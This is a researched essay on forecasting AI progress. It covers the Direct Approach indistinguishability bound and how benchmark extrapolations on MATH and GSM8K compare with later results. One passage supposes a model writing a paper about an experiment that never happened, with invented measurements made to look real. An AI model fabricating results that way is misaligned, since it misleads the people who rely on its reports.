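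An ideal judge would know exactly how likely each next token is in human text and in the model's text. The logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities measures how much evidence the token gives about which source it came from. Over human text, the average evidence per token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It equals the model's loss, L, minus the entropy of the text. If the fitted floor E is that entropy, the average evidence per token is the reducible loss, L − E.

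The judge starts undecided and stops at 90 percent confidence, which means odds of 9 to 1. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. Nine times in ten the judge stops at the right answer, and once in ten at the wrong one, so the average evidence at the end is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or 1.76. Dividing by the evidence per token gives the number of tokens required:

k = s × 1.76 / (L − E)

Here s is a "slowdown factor": a human judge notices less than an ideal one and so needs s times as much text. Barnett and Besiroglu call k the model's k-performance. They illustrate it with chess, counting moves instead of tokens. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster, and most games end well before that, the program should play about as well as a grandmaster.

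Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.25 nats per token, so an ideal judge would distinguish its text from human writing after about 7 tokens. If a human expert needs 50 times as many tokens (a slowdown of 50), the figure would be about 350 tokens, or about 260 words.

Now take a scientific paper as the target. Epoch AI puts the average length at 5,600 tokens. With the same slowdown, the ideal judge must need 112 tokens, so the reducible loss has to fall to 1.76/112, or 0.0157. Under the original Chinchilla formula, the cheapest model with that loss has about 10^14 parameters and trains on 5 × 10^16 tokens, which takes 3 × 10^31 FLOP. Other values of the slowdown give very different answers:

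| Slowdown factor | Tokens an ideal judge must need | Reducible loss required | Training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 560 | 0.0031 | 1 × 10^36 |
| 50 | 112 | 0.0157 | 3 × 10^31 |
| 250 | 22 | 0.078 | 9 × 10^26 |

The estimates differ so much because making a model's text indistinguishable from human text over ten times the length requires a tenfold cut in reducible loss, which takes 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute. They also depend on the scaling law's fitted constants. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected Chinchilla fit, the estimate in the middle row falls to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, around a hundredth as much.

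Barnett suggested estimating the slowdown from experience with Chinchilla. In his view, someone who thinks the model can write a coherent tweet but not a short blog post should choose a value between 10 and 50. In his blog post *A proposed method for forecasting TAI* (2023), he used this kind of reasoning to reach a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 methods, and a "reasonable hard upper bound" of 10^40. He also wrote that the framework would most likely be useless for forecasting, though he thought the existing alternatives were probably worse.

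### Why it was an upper bound, and how it became a date

Barnett and Besiroglu assume that indistinguishability implies competence. If a model were worse than human experts at something that shows in its text, a judge could use that weakness to identify it. But competence does not imply indistinguishability, since a Go program can beat every human and still play in a recognisably inhuman way. Perfect imitation is therefore one sufficient route to human-level performance, and others may need much less compute. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, liked the approach but wanted this limitation stated more prominently. He described its output as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on the scaling laws continuing to hold.

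Sempere also questioned the model of the judge. A judge who knows that they update too slowly could update faster, so he thought it more likely that people sometimes misread which way the evidence points. The formula also assumes that the judge stops almost exactly at 90 percent, but a rare, obvious blunder in a model's otherwise nearly perfect output would take the judge from doubt to near-certainty at once. He expected this error to be small, and thought that most of the uncertainty lay in whether the scaling laws would continue to hold. He also noted that the Chinchilla formula has many adjustable constants, but had no strong opinion on whether it was overfitted to past data.

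Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* (2023) forecasts the date of transformative AI by combining the compute requirement with projections of spending, hardware and training methods. Transformative AI means AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution if widely deployed. Epoch AI polled its staff for the two most important inputs, the length of text and the slowdown factor. The 80 percent range for the length of text was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The slowdown factor had a median of 53 and a 70 percent range of 10 to 290. Under the Chinchilla formula, the range of text lengths alone corresponds to 13 orders of magnitude of compute. If the two guesses are independent, the middle 80 percent of the combined distribution covers about 18 orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised Cotra's report for a distribution more than 20 orders of magnitude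 wide.

Epoch AI then made two adjustments. It lowered the probability of requirements near or below 10^25 FLOP, since runs of that size had not produced transformative AI. And because the method gives an upper bound, it shrank every estimate's distance from 10^25, in orders of magnitude, to five sevenths, so a requirement of 10^32 became 10^30. Epoch AI chose five sevenths by judgement rather than measurement.

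The resulting median date is 2029, with a 57 percent chance by 2030 and 85 percent by 2050. An earlier version gave a median of 2036, before Epoch AI introduced the upper-bound adjustment and revised its figures for spending and algorithmic progress. Epoch AI described the model as an illustration of what extrapolation implies, not as its staff's overall view.

*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* (2023) took some of the Direct Approach model's inputs from a forecasting tournament on catastrophic risks. With inputs from the tournament's superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), the model gave a 53 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters gave 3.75 percent when asked directly. With the tournament experts' inputs, the model gave 65 percent, while the experts themselves gave 16 percent. The forecasters either did not believe the model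 or had not thought through what their inputs implied.

Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* (2024) tried different values for the text length and the slowdown. Changes that seemed plausible to the research group moved the median date decades later. Using the corrected Chinchilla constants moved it earlier.

### How much smarter a lower loss makes a model

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, accepted almost everything that enthusiasts for scaling believed, including that loss would keep falling, perhaps to the entropy of text, and that a perfect predictor of text would need most human abilities, but argued that this doesn't show how quickly a model becomes smarter as its loss falls. The loss curves matter a great deal for the near future if a noticeable improvement takes one order of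 magnitude of scaling, but hardly at all if it takes 100 orders of magnitude. The important abilities might even depend on a final reduction in loss that is too small to measure.

Finnveden's method measures a rate, in benchmark points per order of magnitude, but nostalgebraist doubted that such scores measure ability. GPT-3 was tested using prompts that contained a few worked examples, so a larger model may score higher because it is better at the task or because it is better at inferring the task from the prompt. On most of the tests, GPT-3 did only about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had received extra training on each task. Either the prompts failed to bring out much of GPT-3's ability, or the extra parameters had added little.

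A reader called janus replied that small gains in reliability can make a large difference on long tasks. If a task takes 100 tokens and a single bad token ruins it, a model that gets each token right 90 percent of the time succeeds about 3 times in 100,000. At 99 percent it succeeds 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent about 90 percent of the time. In nostalgebraist's view, this matters only for tasks where models are passing through that range of reliability. Writing ordinary prose also involves a long series of choices, yet its quality had improved smoothly.

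The essay also predicted that larger models would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but that this would achieve little. That prediction was wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025. The objection about rates still stands, partly because those systems had reasoning training as well as greater scale, so their success cannot show how much a given drop in pretraining loss contributed.

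*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) offers one reason why the rate is so hard to find. Average loss combines thousands of separate changes, which hides the fact that some tokens become easier to predict while others hardly change. The paper's method forecasts benchmark scores from the losses on individual tokens and the model's earlier scores. In 2023, a commenter on Barnett's blog post raised a related worry that if developers have already used all the scientific papers they can find, training on other text might keep lowering the average loss without making the model any better at science.

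### Imitating text and doing the task

*Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* (Joar Skalse, 2023) collects reasons to doubt that larger language models would lead to general intelligence. Skalse was not presenting his own view and did not think any of the arguments was decisive. One concerns a lookup table that stores every passage of its training text with the word that followed. With enough text and storage, the table could also lower its prediction loss to the entropy of the text, the minimum possible. Nobody would try to build an intelligent machine this way, because it would require an impractical amount of text. Eventual success at prediction therefore doesn't show that a method is a practical route to intelligence, and the argument for scaling depends entirely on how fast neural networks improve with scale.

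Another argument is that predicting words need not bring other skills. A language model learns to write what would be unsurprising on the internet, which is different from finding things out as a scientist must. Chess programs came to play excellently by searching through possible moves, although people once assumed they would need human-like strategic concepts. A commenter answered that some internet text records people reasoning, forming hypotheses and analysing experiments, and that the simplest program able to predict such text might have to do the same. Skalse replied that training does not necessarily find the simplest program and might instead find an enormous collection of shallow rules that together produce convincing text.

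The Direct Approach is less exposed to this objection than most arguments from scaling, because it does not depend on how the model works inside. If the model relied on shallow rules that fail on new problems, its text would contain traces that the judge could use to tell it from human writing. GPT-3 was already better than people at guessing the next word, which Skalse mentions as a difficulty for the usual argument. This does not affect the Direct Approach, because the judge only compares the model's writing with human writing.

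But a text can be a perfect imitation and still be useless. A model could write a paper about an experiment that never took place, inventing measurements with the right spread and the usual number of surprises. The ideal judge in the formula uses only the probability of each text, so invented results drawn from the right distribution would pass. Barnett recognised that research involves designing experiments and collecting data, and he answered that a paper of real quality, free of fraud, must come from a process that did those things. That is true, but such quality depends on facts outside the text, which the loss does not measure. For work of this kind, the compute at which the text becomes indistinguishable is not a reliable upper bound on the compute needed to do the work.

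For tasks whose only product is text, such as a proof or a computer program, the bound has held so far but has been very loose. With a slowdown of 50, the Chinchilla formula gives a model trained on Grok 4's compute a k of about 1,000 tokens. Three years of methods improving two- to sixfold a year would raise that to between 1,400 and 2,400. Current models routinely write correct programs several times as long. They got there sooner because reasoning training rewards a correct answer whether or not it reads like a person's, and because a model's work can be good even though readers can often recognise its style.

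Both forecasts also treat human-level performance as a fixed point that a model reaches at some amount of training. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, instead plots the score on a task against the money spent on the attempt, with one curve for the agent and another for a human. On most tasks today, extra spending stops improving the agent's score sooner than the human's, so the same model can be ahead of a human on a small budget and behind on a large one.

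## The MATH benchmark: the claim that 40% would need 10^35 parameters

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. It also contains the estimate that a score of 40% would need 10^35 parameters. That estimate comes from a straight line through benchmark scores plotted against model size, whereas Finnveden and Epoch AI both based their estimates on loss.

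The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. Each has a worked solution and one final answer, such as 2/3, which a program compares with the model's. The problems aren't multiple choice, so blind guessing rarely succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues split them into 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. They chose competition problems because standard school methods seldom solve them, and the solver has to find an approach as well as carry it out.

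Six university students each spent up to an hour on the same 20 problems, without a calculator, to provide a human comparison. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, or 40 percent. The others solved 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18, and one of the two who solved 18 had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. All six studied computer science, and four had co-written the paper, which presented the scores only as a rough guide.

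The best language model scored 6.9 percent on MATH. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that, if the trend was log-linear, a model would need around 10^35 parameters to reach 40 percent. They called this impractical and concluded that large gains would take "new algorithmic advancements from the broader research community". GPT-3, the largest model they tested, was 24 orders of magnitude smaller. Closing that gap would take about 80 years at the pace worked out earlier, 3.3 years per order of magnitude in parameters.

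### Reconstructing the number

The published scores are enough to reproduce the estimate.

| Model | Parameters | How it learned the task | Score on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | exercises, then MATH problems | 5.4% |
| GPT-2 | 0.3 billion | exercises, then MATH problems | 6.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.7 billion | exercises, then MATH problems | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | exercises, then MATH problems | 6.9% |
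| GPT-3 | 13 billion | MATH problems only | 5.6% |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | eight examples in the prompt | 3.0% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | eight examples in the prompt | 5.2% |

The exercises are a collection called AMPS, more than five million school and university problems that the researchers took from Khan Academy or generated by computer. From the smallest GPT-2 to the largest, the number of parameters grows 15-fold, or 1.176 tenfold increases, and the score rises by 1.5 points, or 1.28 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, the 33.1 points between 6.9 and 40 percent would take about 26 more tenfold increases. Starting from 1.5 billion parameters, that gives roughly 10^35.

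So the forecast extrapolates over 26 orders of magnitude from measurements that span little more than one, and it depends on a difference of about 75 problems out of 5,000. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of that difference is 0.48 points. The 95 percent range for the true gain is then 0.56 to 2.44 points, which puts the estimate anywhere from 10^25 to 10^79 parameters. Both models faced the same problems, so the errors in their scores are probably positively correlated, which would make the real range somewhat narrower. But the range accounts only for sampling error in the choice of test problems, and it assumes that the line is straight.

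A logistic curve, the usual form of S-curve, instead assumes that the log-odds of the score p, ln(p/(1−p)), rise by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in parameters. The two GPT-2 scores have log-odds of −2.86 and −2.60, which works out to a rise of 0.22 per tenfold increase. A score of 40 percent has log-odds of −0.41, which the curve reaches after just under 10 more tenfold increases, at about 10^19 parameters. Both curves pass exactly through the same two points, but their estimates differ by a factor of 10^16.

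| Scores used | Curve | Parameters needed for 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest and largest GPT-2 | straight line | 10^35 |
| The same, with sampling error | straight line | 10^25 to 10^79 |
| All four GPT-2 models | straight line | 10^36 |
| Smallest and largest GPT-2 | logistic | 10^19 |
| The same, with sampling error | logistic | 10^15 to 10^36 |
| The same, prealgebra problems only | straight line | 10^21 |
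| The two prompted GPT-3 models | straight line | 10^29 |

In number theory and intermediate algebra, the largest GPT-2 scored slightly below the smallest, so a line through those scores never reaches 40 percent. The 40 percent target is also uncertain, since it matches one student's score of 8 out of 20, which has a standard error of 11 percentage points. On the straight-line extrapolation, each extra point in the target multiplies the required model size by six.

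The GPT-3 scores fit none of these curves. A model of 175 billion parameters did worse than a GPT-2 less than a hundredth its size, and scores do not rise with size across all seven results, because the two families were prepared differently. Outsiders could not use OpenAI's interface to train GPT-3 on a collection as large as AMPS, and could not train the 175-billion-parameter model at all. The estimate therefore describes the effect of making GPT-2 larger while the rest of its training and use stays as it was in 2021.

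Hendrycks and colleagues also reported evidence that other changes could matter more than size. A GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters did about as well without the exercises as the smallest GPT-2 did with them, so they estimated that the exercises helped as much as a 130-fold increase in size. They also asked the largest GPT-2 to write out a full solution before answering, and its score fell from 6.9 to 5.3 percent. They suspected that an early mistake in a solution derailed everything after it, and expected written steps to help once models made fewer such mistakes, a change that the straight-line extrapolation doesn't account for.

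Later work gives some idea of how far such a curve can be extrapolated. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, fitted power laws with a floor to the mathematics scores of Pythia, an open family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They then left out the largest model and tried to predict its scores from those of the others. On grade-school word problems, the forecast from compute became reliable only when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the largest. Results on MATH were mixed, with one exponent stabilizing three orders of magnitude below the largest model and another not until one order below.

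Their fit for MATH also levels off. The curve implies that even with unlimited training compute and 10,000 attempts at each problem, Pythia models would solve only about 64 percent of the problems. Other models have since solved a much larger share with one attempt per problem, so the ceiling must result from Pythia and its training. A fitted ceiling is therefore no better evidence about models in general than a fitted slope.

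### What Minerva changed

A Google model with 62 billion parameters passed 40 percent on MATH in June 2022. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, took PaLM at three sizes and trained it further on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages with mathematical notation. They called the resulting models Minerva. At test time they gave each model four problems with worked solutions, and the model wrote out its own steps before the final answer, a practice known as chain of thought. They also tried majority voting, which takes the model's most common answer over many attempts at the same problem. They drew 256 answers per problem from the two smaller models and 64 from the largest.

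| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva | Minerva with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The PaLM column is the closest available test of the 2021 GPT-2 trend, because its models were designed to differ only in size. Extending the GPT-2 line gives a score of about 10 percent at 540 billion parameters. PaLM scored 8.8 percent at that size without special training in mathematics, which supports the pessimists. But PaLM's scores rose faster with size, by 4.1 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters compared with 1.28 on the GPT-2 line. Extending PaLM's line puts 40 percent at about 10^19 parameters, and a logistic curve through the same two end points puts it at 4 × 10^13. The straight-line estimate therefore fell by 16 orders of magnitude in a year, before any special training on technical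 text.

The slope measured in 2021 may have been shallow because training on MATH raises weak models' scores for reasons that have little to do with solving problems. When Lewkowycz and colleagues trained the smallest PaLM on the 7,500 practice problems, its score rose from 1.5 to 5.6 percent, almost the same as that of a GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters. Such a model may be learning what answers to these problems tend to look like. If four points of every GPT-2 score came from this, an S-curve fitted to the remainder would reach 40 percent at about 10^14 parameters. This explanation is a guess, but the calculation shows that a small constant contribution can hide a much steeper slope when all the scores are near the bottom of the scale.

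Training on technical text made the largest difference at any fixed size. It added 12.6 points to the smallest model, 23.2 to the middle one and 24.8 to the largest, and the smallest Minerva beat a PaLM more than 60 times its size. The largest model's score nearly quadrupled after training on 26 billion additional tokens, about 3 percent of the 780 billion in its original training. The smaller two trained on far more additional tokens, 109 and 164 billion, so the gain from the middle to the largest model in the Minerva column probably understates the effect of size.

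Voting added 11.3, 15.8 and 16.7 percentage points at the three model sizes. At each size, it roughly doubled the odds, meaning the number of problems solved for each one missed. Voting works because wrong answers to a problem tend to differ from one another, while right answers agree. The gain soon levels off, and 64 answers gave 97 percent of the score that much larger samples reached. Voting leaves the model unchanged but uses more inference compute, the computing power needed to answer questions, which is not included in a forecast of parameters.

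The share of the improvement attributed to size depends on the order in which size, text and voting are added. Size contributes 7.3 of the 48.8 points if it is increased first, from the smallest PaLM to the largest, and 24.9 if it is increased after text and voting are added. The three reinforced one another, so the slope for size measured without text and voting was a poor guide to the slope with them.

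These scores could be inflated in two ways. First, some MATH problems are available on the web, so the model might have seen them in training. Lewkowycz and colleagues took the 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had answered correctly with the most votes, searched for them in the mathematical web pages in its training data, and found none. They also reworded 20 problems or changed their numbers, and the model did about as well on the new versions. Second, the model can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. After reading its solutions to 100 problems by hand, they estimated that this happened in 8 percent of its correct answers, and in 30 percent at the hardest level. Excluding such answers would lower the 43.4 percent score to about 40 percent, and the 2021 estimate of the parameters needed to reach 40 percent would still be too high by some 24 orders of magnitude.

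Scores also rose without Minerva's specialised training. In the same tests, OpenAI's general-purpose model davinci-002 scored 19.1 percent with a single answer per problem, nearly three times the 2021 record.

### What forecasters expected

Paid forecasters had also expected faster progress than the straight line implied, though far slower than what happened. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the MATH paper, set up a contest in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate predictions. The forecasters expected the best score to be 12.7 percent by the end of June 2022, 21 percent a year later, 31 percent in 2024 and 52 percent in June 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 forecast surprisingly high, but Minerva almost reached it three years early, with a score of 50.3 percent.

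Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, doubted that the contest's small prizes or clumsy interface explained the poor forecasts, because he had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, for a separate forecast without those problems. The June 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of that group's forecast for 2026. He thought most machine-learning researchers would have done worse, and recalled someone telling his team that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

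The forecasts looked so bad partly by chance, because Google released the Minerva result on the day the first question closed. If Google had released it a day later, the record would still have been 6.9 percent and the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high. Because scores move in jumps, a forecast for a single date is a poor test of a forecaster's understanding, and the later years are better evidence. In a separate tournament in 2022, superforecasters who had not taken Minerva into account initially gave a 5 percent chance of a score above 55 percent in 2024. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament's participants underestimated progress on MATH, and superforecasters underestimated AI progress in general more than any other group.

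The record rose to 69.6 percent by June 2023, when OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 on step-by-step solutions. This time Steinhardt had published his own forecast a year ahead, and the result fell at its 41st percentile, slightly below his median. He had listed the changes that could raise the score, such as larger models and better use of written steps, and estimated how much each would add. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, found that most of the sources of improvement he had listed did contribute. But he had forgotten that new models would also train on more text, and had overlooked that a new record-holder might have less mathematical training than Minerva.

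Forecasts of this kind have since been more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems, was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The best score at the time of the forecast was 2 percent, or 24 percent after OpenAI presented its model o3. Linear extrapolation from earlier models' sizes would not have helped there either, and by then the forecasters had seen several benchmarks go from almost nothing to half solved within a year or two.

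By the start of 2025, the best accuracy on MATH was 94.8 percent, which left little room for improvement. That figure is the resolution of Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus.

### The same size, four years later

Perhaps the most direct comparison with the original estimate comes from models no larger than the GPT-2 that scored 6.9 percent. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested many small models under uniform conditions because they suspected that published gains often came from lucky runs or favourable settings. They averaged three runs on MATH500, a subset of 500 test problems. The following models all have about 1.5 billion parameters.

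| Model | Main difference in training | Score on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, base | general text | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5, instruct | further training to follow instructions | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, base | mathematical text | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, instruct | mathematical text and instructions | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Qwen2.5-Math trained on a larger model's reasoning | 84.9% |

At a fixed size, scores range from 3 to 85 percent. Training to follow instructions is unlikely to have taught the model enough mathematics to explain the jump from 3.3 to 57.5 percent, so the low score probably reflects a failure to present answers in the required way more than a failure to find them. The scores that Hendrycks and colleagues measured in 2021 may also have depended partly on how answers were presented. If so, a trend in those scores partly reflected something other than reasoning.

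The last model is distilled, meaning that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained it to imitate solutions written by a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Its 85 percent score shows that a network with 1.5 billion parameters can have the skills that MATH tests, but not that it could have learned them without a large model to learn from. R1's own ability came from reasoning training as well as size. The small model also uses far more computing power on each problem than GPT-2 did, because Hochlehnert and colleagues let it write up to about 32,000 tokens, whereas GPT-2 had to answer straight away.

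The model that scored 85 percent on MATH did much worse on harder problems, scoring 22.3 percent on the 2025 edition of AIME, the contest that supplied some of MATH's most difficult questions. The problems in MATH have been public since 2021, so later models may have seen some of them in training, which could explain part of the difference. AIME's greater difficulty probably explains much more of it.

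### What the authors got right

Read as a conditional statement, the 2021 claim has never been refuted, because nobody has built a GPT-2 with 10^35 parameters, and nobody will. Hendrycks and colleagues used the number to argue that developers should not wait for size alone to solve competition mathematics, and they were right. Plain PaLM, at 360 times the size of the largest GPT-2, still scored below 10 percent on MATH. Progress came from mathematical training text, written steps and voting, and later from reasoning training. The 2021 paper had already tried the first two. Mathematical training text gave its best result, while written steps gave disappointing results that Hendrycks and colleagues expected to improve.

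In the same paper, they predicted from rising trends that larger models would soon master several other tests of language and logic, so they were not sceptical of scale in general. But MATH scores hardly moved as models grew, and they attributed this to the problems themselves, when the cause was how models of that time were trained and prompted. They wrongly assumed that the slope was stable and that size would still contribute little once better methods arrived. Among the Minerva models with voting, a 63-fold increase in size doubled the score.

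The "new algorithmic advancements" were also nearer than the phrase suggested. Continuing to train on better text was an established technique, and voting takes a few lines of code. An estimate that makes one method look impractical doesn't show how long it will take to find a better one, and in this case it took little more than a year.

By late 2026, AI had progressed from school competition problems to the best-known open problems in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several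 proof-checking programs.

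## Grade-school word problems: the claim that 80% would need 10^16 parameters

Seven months after the MATH paper, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) made a similar forecast about much easier problems. It introduced GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, and estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters, 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80 percent of them. If parameter counts grow tenfold every 3.3 years, a model that large would arrive around 2037.

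In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the solver must work out how many each person gets. Every problem takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. Paid workers wrote the problems and explained the solutions in ordinary language. Cobbe and colleagues told them not to reuse settings or templates, so that a model could not succeed by learning a few patterns. They set aside 1,319 problems for testing and used the other 7,473 for training.

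### Rebuilding the estimate

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 3 to 175 billion parameters, which means they trained them further on examples of the task. Each model went through the training problems 20 times and then wrote one solution to each test problem. A calculator did the calculations that the model marked for it, so the main difficulty was choosing the right steps. The model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6 percent of the test problems.

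The forecast assumes a log-linear trend, and Cobbe and colleagues called it a naive extrapolation. They gave the largest model's score only as a point on a graph, but the forecast implies its approximate value. Going from 6 billion to 10^16 parameters takes 6.2 tenfold increases, and the score has to rise by 59.4 points to reach 80 percent, or about 9.5 points per tenfold increase. Going from 6 billion to 175 billion parameters takes about 1.5 tenfold increases, which puts the largest model at about 35 percent.

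Changing that score by up to two points in either direction gives estimates from about 10^15 to 6 × 10^16 parameters. Sampling error in the choice of test problems gives a range of roughly 10^15 to 10^18, which spans three orders of magnitude, compared with 54 for the MATH estimate. The shape of the curve also matters much less than it did for MATH, where the two curves differed by a factor of 10^16. Here, a logistic curve through the same two scores reaches 80 percent at about 2 × 10^15 parameters, a fifth of the published figure. The difference is smaller because scores of 20 to 35 percent lie on the part of an S-curve that is already climbing, where a straight line is a fair approximation.

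So this forecast had few of the statistical weaknesses of the MATH estimate, but it was still too high by a factor of millions. The error must come from what it held fixed.

Cobbe and colleagues also considered adding training problems instead of parameters. Scores did not follow a straight line as the number of problems grew, which made extrapolation harder, but they thought the 175-billion-parameter model would need at least 100 times more problems, or about 750,000, to reach 80 percent.

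### Verifiers and written steps

Cobbe and colleagues used the estimate to argue for methods that scale better, and most of their paper is about one such method, verification. A verifier is a second model that estimates the probability that a proposed solution is correct. To train one, they first fine-tuned a model, the generator, for two passes over the training problems. The generator then produced 100 solutions to each problem, and a program marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They trained the verifier to predict these marks. At test time, the generator produced 100 solutions to each new problem, and the system submitted the one the verifier scored highest.

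With a verifier, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, a gain equivalent to a 30-fold increase in size. The method needed a fairly large training set, because with few problems the verifier memorised answers and gave no benefit. Scores rose as the number of solutions generated per problem increased to about 400, then fell, probably because a wider search turned up more wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

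As with voting on MATH, using fewer parameters required more inference compute. Generating 100 solutions with the smaller model takes over three times as much compute as generating one with the larger model, and running the verifier on all 100 adds more.

In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained the 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, without written steps, and its score fell from 20.6 to 5.2 percent. At 9.5 points per tenfold increase in size, that is the loss expected from making the model about 40 times smaller. On MATH, written steps had lowered the score of a much weaker model, so their value seems to depend on how reliably a model can carry out each step.

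### Past 80 percent

In 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google found that they could get the benefit of written steps without fine-tuning. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they gave PaLM eight worked examples in the prompt. With 540 billion parameters, PaLM solved about 18 percent of GSM8K when the examples showed only answers, and 57 percent when they showed the steps. The OpenAI trend line gives 39 percent at that size. Majority voting over 40 answers then raised PaLM's score to 74 percent, six points short of the 80 percent target, with less than 1/18,000 of the predicted parameters.

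By the end of 2023, several much smaller systems had passed 80 percent. Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) developed the smallest and compared it with the others in *TinyGSM*.

| System | Parameters | Score on GSM8K | How many times smaller than 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath | 70 billion | 82.3% | 140,000 |
| ToRA-Code | 34 billion | 80.7% | 290,000 |
| OVM, with a verifier | 7 billion + 7 billion | 84.7% | 710,000 |
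| TinyGSM, with a verifier | 1.3 billion + 1.3 billion | 81.5% | 3.8 million |

Counting only the model that writes the solutions, the last ratio is 7.7 million.

Liu and colleagues started from Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model that solved 44.6 percent of the test problems by writing short programs. They had GPT-3.5, a much more capable OpenAI model, invent variations on the GSM8K training problems and write a Python program to solve each one. About a third of the new problems contained irrelevant information. This produced 12.3 million problems with solutions for around $3,600. They discarded programs that would not run but did not check whether the answers were right. Training Phi-1.5 on these problems raised its score to 68.2 percent.

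By then, the model's main weakness was inconsistency. In 32 attempts at each problem, it found the right answer at least once for 94 percent of the problems. A verifier trained on the model's own attempts at the original GSM8K training problems chose the best of 48 solutions, which raised the score to 81.5 percent, compared with 77.4 percent for GPT-3.5 itself.

Model size still mattered, though less than the training material. A model with 125 million parameters scored 63.1 percent after the same training, so a tenfold increase in size added about 5 points. That is a smaller gain per tenfold increase than OpenAI measured in 2021, but from a much higher starting score. When the verifier grew along with the generator, the same increase in size added 12.6 points.

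Cobbe and colleagues got better results by pairing a large generator with a small verifier than the other way around. Liu and colleagues found the opposite. Their small generator with a large verifier scored 76.1 percent, compared with 71.7 percent for the reverse, perhaps because they had trained the small generator so much that it was already nearly as accurate as the larger one.

The 2021 guess about data was more accurate than the one about size. TinyGSM has about 1,600 times as many problems as the GSM8K training set, so the requirement of at least 100 times more was reasonable. Cobbe and colleagues could not count on having a model that would write millions of problems for a few thousand dollars. Like the distilled model that did well on MATH, the small model had to learn from a larger one.

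### Whether the scores show reasoning

A defender of the original estimate could reply that these systems passed the test without acquiring the reasoning ability it was meant to measure. TinyGSM consists of millions of variations on problems from the same source as the test. A model trained on it might recognise the type of problem and fill in the numbers, which would not help with an unfamiliar type. The dataset might even include some test problems, since GPT-3.5 could have been trained on them and reproduced them when generating it.

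Liu and colleagues looked for copied problems by searching for shared runs of 13 words, ignoring numbers, and found matches for 22 of 11 million questions. They acknowledged that this check cannot catch paraphrases. Their model scored 75.6 percent without further training on SVAMP, a different set of arithmetic problems with deliberately confusing variations. That is evidence of some transfer, although the problems underlying SVAMP are easier than those in GSM8K.

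A more direct way to test for memorised problems is to write new ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Their workers wrote 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. The new problems matched GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers. Other workers, shown four old problems and one new one, picked out the new one 22 percent of the time, barely better than chance. People given 15 minutes solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones.

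| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% |
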